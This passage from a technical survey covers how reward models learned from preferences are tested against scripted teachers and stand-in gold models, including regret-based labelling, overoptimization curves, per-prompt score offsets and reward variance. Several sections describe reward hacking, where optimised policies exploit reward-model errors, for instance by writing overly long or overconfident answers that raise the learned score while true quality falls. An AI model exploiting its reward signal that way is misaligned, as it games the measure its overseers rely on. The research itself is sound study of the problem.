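When outcomes are partly random, the formula above would blame an agent for bad luck. Knox and colleagues remove this effect by comparing V* with the expected result of each action:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high return, but it still has positive regret if buying it was a bad decision.

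In the first section's choice between a safe action and a gamble, a teacher who compares returns without error gives the same labels whether the prize is 9 or 11. A teacher who compares regret without error prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, whether it wins or loses, and prefers the safe action when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret labels always determines the best policies, with or without noise, if the learner knows that the teacher compares regret. This is because the segments with the lowest regret contain only best actions, so the top of the ranking shows what to do in each state.

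They also compared the two rules on 100 randomly generated delivery maps. A scripted teacher labelled three-step segments by return or by regret, and the learner assumed the same rule. Learning from regret produced near-optimal policies more often at every number of labels tested. This is evidence that regret labels are more informative, but it doesn't show which labels people give.

The regret rule needs more computation. To predict a label, the learner must know the best behaviour under its current reward, which changes throughout training. Knox and colleagues approximate that behaviour by choosing the best from a set of policies prepared in advance.

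### People who had learned the reward

Knox and colleagues studied how people compare segments when they already know the reward. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, explained the delivery game's rewards as dollar amounts, and had them drive the van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because the participants knew the reward, a mismatch between their preferences and the summed rewards is more likely to come from how they judged than from what they wanted.

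The participants paid attention to where a segment started and ended. Among pairs with the same difference in return, they tended to favour the segment that left the van in a better position. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in the two groups that had enough data for a test.

| How the model predicts people's choices | Average loss on held-out preferences |
|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.69 |
| Difference in return | 0.62 |
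| Difference in regret | 0.57 |

Knox and colleagues fitted a separate scale for each rule, so the regret rule's advantage does not come from the size of the rewards. But its loss of 0.57 means it gave people's actual choices a probability of only about 57% on average (as a geometric mean), compared with 54% for the return rule and 50% for guessing. Pairs that people called equal raise these losses, because no model can get below 0.69 on them. Still, both rules describe people's choices only roughly. In the game, bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to find, so people could not have followed the regret rule exactly even if they had tried.

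The rewards learned from these preferences differed less than one might expect from the theory. Knox and colleagues divided the data into equal parts and learned a reward from each part twice, once under each rule. With about 180 or more preferences, both rules always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret rule's average return was almost always slightly higher. With between 18 and 90 preferences, the regret rule reached near-optimal policies more often.

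Without a second batch of pairs, though, the return rule did worse than driving at random. The researchers collected that batch only to improve the rule's results. People's departure from the assumed rule therefore did little harm when the learner had enough well-chosen pairs, but a lot when it didn't. These results all come from one map with 100 cells.

### Changing how people label

An engineer can try to change how people label instead of changing the learner's model of people. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either how good the decisions were or how desirable the outcome was, and that training or the labelling screen can influence which they judge. On the screen, the engineer could ask "Which driver made better decisions?" or "Which result would you rather have?" In the lottery example, people should give opposite answers to these two kinds of question about a winning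 ticket.

The instructions in the robotics studies already influence labels in this way. A person who must mark down an ant for walking away from the goal is judging where the ant's movement leads, which is closer to regret than to the sum of rewards. In Kitchen, where a robot arm must complete four household jobs, An and colleagues told labellers to break ties against a robot that also did irrelevant jobs, such as turning on a burner. The task reward neither adds nor subtracts points for those jobs, so the instructions added a new goal.

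Such instructions can make labels more consistent and easier to learn from, but they also make the labels weaker evidence of how people would judge without instructions. If labellers follow a rule they would not have chosen, a learner can fit their answers very well and still recover the instructions instead of what the labellers want. An engineer can check for this by having people who have not read the instructions compare the trained agents.

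### What each kind of test can establish

A failure with a scripted teacher is informative even if people label differently. If an algorithm can't learn from a program that follows the assumed rule exactly, the cause is in the algorithm, the data or the reward network. Programs can also label far more pairs than people can. In the robot-arm experiments of the video-based study, where people supplied the labels, each method had only ten test episodes per task. The study's agent lifted a banana in eight of ten episodes and the comparison agent in five, a difference that could easily be chance.

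Success with a scripted teacher is weaker evidence, because the teacher is usually built on the same assumption as the learner. An engineer can make the test harder by writing a teacher that labels by regret and giving its labels to a learner that assumes summed rewards. B-Pref's faulty teachers do not cover this case, because none of their labels depend on what could happen after the clip.

A harder script can test whether an algorithm still works when labels depart from its assumption in a particular way, but not whether people's labels depart from it in that way. To find that out, researchers need human labels on the same pairs, and they need to know what the labellers wanted. In a simple task, they can teach people a reward first, as in the delivery game. The comparison is much harder when people bring goals that nobody has written down, because a disagreement with the program may then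 mean that the program's reward is wrong.

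## Language-model reward models tested against a stand-in for the truth

A scripted teacher is hard to write for text, because no program can add up points for a helpful answer. Researchers therefore use a strong reward model as a stand-in and treat its scores as the truth. They use it to label pairs of answers, train weaker reward models on those labels, train policies against the weaker models, and then score the policies' answers with the stand-in. As with a scripted teacher, they can look up the "true" reward of any answer, which would be far too expensive with human judges.

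### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their stand-in, the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels.

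Gao and colleagues then optimised a policy against each learned reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. For both methods they measured the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for 4 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

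$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient α sets the early gain and β sets the later decline. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. Beyond that point, extra answers mainly add chances of selecting one whose reward-model score is too high. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

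Larger reward models led to higher gold scores that declined more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

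Gao and colleagues expect the decline to come mainly from errors that get worse as the answers become less like the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length and the policy then writes answers that are far too long. The spinning arm in Reacher was the same kind of failure. Simple random error in the learned scores cannot explain the decline. If a learned score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the learned score is a gain in the gold score, so the gold score keeps rising. Other kinds of noise could make it fall.

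The labels had no noise, so they did not determine the scale of the learned scores. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, then rescaled the learned scores to fit the gold model's preference probabilities. They did this after the experiments, so it affects the plots but not the policies. Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so in those runs the reward's scale could not change its weight relative to a penalty.

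### How much more labels help

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had found that more labels raised the gold score but had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues looked for one, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the stand-in for the truth, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 labels. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt.

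The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. Under this rule, going from 30,000 to 300,000 labels adds about four fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000. Their theory treats the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain over the initial policy is then at most

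$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of labels and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M labels cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows roughly as the square root of 2 log m. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and may exploit the reward model's errors.

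The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when labels had no noise. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the evidence for the square root comes from the two larger models. Aouad and colleagues simulated training by reweighting a fixed policy's answers instead of training a policy, so the formula has not been tested on a policy that learns to write new kinds of answer.

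### A separate zero for every prompt

The stand-in compares answers only within a prompt, so each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary offset, as does each unconnected group of clips in the first section. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that adding any constant c(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x does not change the Bradley-Terry loss, the pairwise accuracy or the ranking within each prompt.

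Suppose there are two prompts with two answers each.

| Prompt | Answer | Stand-in's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a name for a cat | First | 1 | 5 |
| | Second | 2 | 6 |
| Explain a tax form | First | 7 | 1 |
| | Second | 8 | 2 |

The learned reward model orders both labelled pairs correctly and gets the score gap within each pair right, so its loss is the same as the stand-in's. But it misorders all four pairs that combine answers from different prompts, and its Pearson correlation with the stand-in over the four answers is −0.92. If the evaluator first subtracts each prompt's average, the correlation becomes 1. An engineer who selects training data by keeping every answer with a learned score above 4 will keep both poor answers and discard both good ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs,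 its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

The offsets don't affect best-of-n sampling, which only compares answers to the same prompt. They also don't change which policy is best in policy training, because they shift the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount. They cancel in the gold curves too, since those compare policies on the same prompts.

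An engineer who needs to compare scores across prompts must collect labels other than same-prompt comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* points out that the theory also allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. It shows that such answers tend to be further apart in quality, which makes the labels more reliable. People may still struggle to compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a cat's name and an explanation of a tax form. Numerical ratings avoid this difficulty, and *Poolwise* notes that fitting a reward to them pulls each prompt's offset towards the average rating. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds labels for whether individual answers exceed two fixed quality thresholds. Its model gives each answer a mean reward and a standard deviation, which the threshold labels make it possible to determine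 and pairwise labels alone do not.

### Why equally accurate reward models teach at different speeds

Within a prompt, the spacing of the scores can still affect training even when their order is perfect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how far apart a reward model places the answers that the policy is likely to write. Their measure is the reward variance for a prompt:

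$$\operatorname{Var}[r]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\right]$$

where y and y′ are two independent answers from the policy.

A policy with four possible answers shows why this matters. The two reward models below rank the answers identically and have the same range.

| Answer | Policy's probability | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | −1 | −1 |
| B | 49.5% | −0.9 | −0.05 |
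| C | 49.5% | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Reward variance | | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each answer, gradient ascent raises the parameter for answer y at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\left(r(y)-V\right)$$

where π(y) is the answer's probability and V is the policy's average reward. Here V is zero, so the parameter for C starts to rise at a rate of 0.45 under the first reward model and 0.025 under the second. The second policy therefore starts to prefer C over B 18 times more slowly.

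No single multiplier turns one reward into the other, so they differ by more than scale. Multiplying the second reward by 18 would restore the gap between B and C but push A and D to −18 and 18. Normalising all scores by one constant does not remove the difference either. If a reward model's scores vary mostly between prompts, dividing them by their overall spread leaves little variation among the answers to any one prompt.

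Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that orders almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model is faster because it gives one very good answer a much higher score than all the others.

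Their main experiment treated ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the truth and used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs, some written by the policy and others taken from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward without changing its order. They normalised all of them to the same scale.

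| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on no policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
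| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Policies trained on the compressed reward improved in true reward significantly more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner than those trained on the true reward, and their true reward could fall.

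After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of answer. These figures cover only about six reward models, and the compressed one strongly influences them. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the five trained reward models identically, so it is impossible to tell from those five which of the two mattered. The compressed reward separates them, but Razin and colleagues built it to be slow.

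A second experiment, with four public reward models, showed that high variance alone is not enough. Training with the model that had the highest variance for every policy raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. The best reward model also differed between policies, because a reward model can separate one policy's likely answers well and another's badly.

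### Errors that help the policy

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of analysis to examine which mistakes in a learned reward slow training.

| Error in the learned reward | Usual effect on the true reward |
|---|---|
| An answer wrongly scores below the policy's average | benign, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes has the wrong score | benign |
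| A likely, mediocre answer has a low score | can be beneficial |
| A bad answer scores above the best one | harmful, because the policy learns the bad answer |
| A likely, bad answer has a middling score | harmful, because the policy may get stuck on it |

The beneficial case follows from the growth rate above. Suppose a policy writes the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time, and each of 79 bad ones 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.62. The parameter for the mediocre answer grows at 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28, and the one for the best answer at 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016. The probability of the best answer therefore falls at first. Once the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time, its average reward is close to 0.8 and learning nearly stops. If the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best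 answer's parameter grows.

Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can delay learning the best one for an arbitrarily long time if the best one starts out rare enough. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and answers that share no features. If the two answers are similar, learning the mediocre one may help with learning the best one.

The proof that errors on rare answers are benign is also limited to a fixed training time, and the longer the training, the rarer an answer must be for errors on it to be benign. In the earlier discussion of penalties, a response that a reference model gave once in 10,000 attempts came to dominate the optimal policy. Both results can hold, because a policy may need a very long time to reach that optimum.

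To apply this theory, Shang and colleagues revised ranking accuracy. A test item contains one preferred answer y⁺ and several rejected ones. Their harm-aware accuracy counts the item as correct if

$$\max_k r(y_k^-)<\max\{r(y^+),\,\bar V\}$$

where V̄ is an estimate of the average learned reward of the policy's own answers. If V̄ is 0.1, a preferred answer with −0.5 and a rejected one with −0.3 no longer count as an error, because the policy is unlikely to learn either. This is too lenient if the preferred answer is excellent, since the policy then misses the chance to learn it. A second version gives more weight to items whose answers the policy is likely to write.

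They tested these measures by training four small language models with 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM standing in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but the Spearman correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Weighting by probability did not consistently help. They report similar trends when measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test set, instead of on the training prompts.

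### RewardBench 2: selection and training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test set of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, safety and factual accuracy. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues used more than one stand-in for the truth. For example, they used programs to check whether answers followed precise instructions, and they checked every mathematics item by hand.

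One part of the test, Ties, also measures the spacing of scores. A prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers. A reward model that gives "red" 5, "green" 1 and "brown" 0.5 ranks both correct answers above the incorrect one, but training on those scores would push a policy much harder towards "red" than away from "brown". Ties gives higher marks to reward models that leave a larger gap between correct and incorrect answers than among the correct ones.

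Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n by having 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven standard tests. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's average RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. Such a high correlation is plausible because choosing the best of 16 answers is nearly the same task as choosing the best of four, as in RewardBench 2. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, however its scores are spaced. But the 113 models varied widely in quality, so the correlation may be much weaker among the best few.

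The result was different when Malik and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. The initial policy averaged 54.1. Low RewardBench 2 scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on that benchmark produced similarly good policies, which averaged around 60. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, which may have hidden differences in training speed and any later decline.

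Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise engineers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model. This fits the finding that the best reward model depends on the policy, although they did not test whether low reward variance caused these failures.

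### When the truth is itself a learned model

Even a reward model that perfectly copied the stand-in, or gold model, would be wrong wherever the gold model's scores differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their design. If the gold model gives higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are right, a policy can become more confident and less accurate while its gold score keeps rising.

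The learned reward models may also share the stand-in's errors because they have similar training data and architectures. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both came from the GPT-3 family. When both models overrate the same answer, the mistake doesn't show up in the gold score, so people might notice a decline sooner than the curves suggest. The stand-in can also be wrong about unusual answers that only a heavily optimised policy writes, so part of a measured decline may be due to the stand-in's own error.

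*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) provides some evidence that language models share errors. Gehrmann asked models whether summaries were supported by their source articles, and their answers matched human labels 70% to 74% of the time. If two such models made independent errors, they would agree with each other about 60% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time, more than the 73% reported for human raters. Mistakes in the human labels could explain some of the shared errors, since two models that both answer correctly are both counted as wrong when the label is wrong.

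Using a second stand-in for the truth helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. Shang and colleagues repeated their tests with another reward model as the stand-in and with a GPT model as the judge, and found similar trends. Their results are therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of ArmoRM, but all three judges are language models and may share errors.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem. In another experiment, Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb, and used a program to check its responses. When one instruction was much easier, giving half the reward for following only one sometimes led the policy to learn just the easier instruction, as the theory predicts for middling scores. In other cases, the policy learned both instructions with partial credit but failed to do so with the all-or-nothing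 reward. For open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer, researchers could ask people to compare answers from the peak of a gold curve with answers from further along it.
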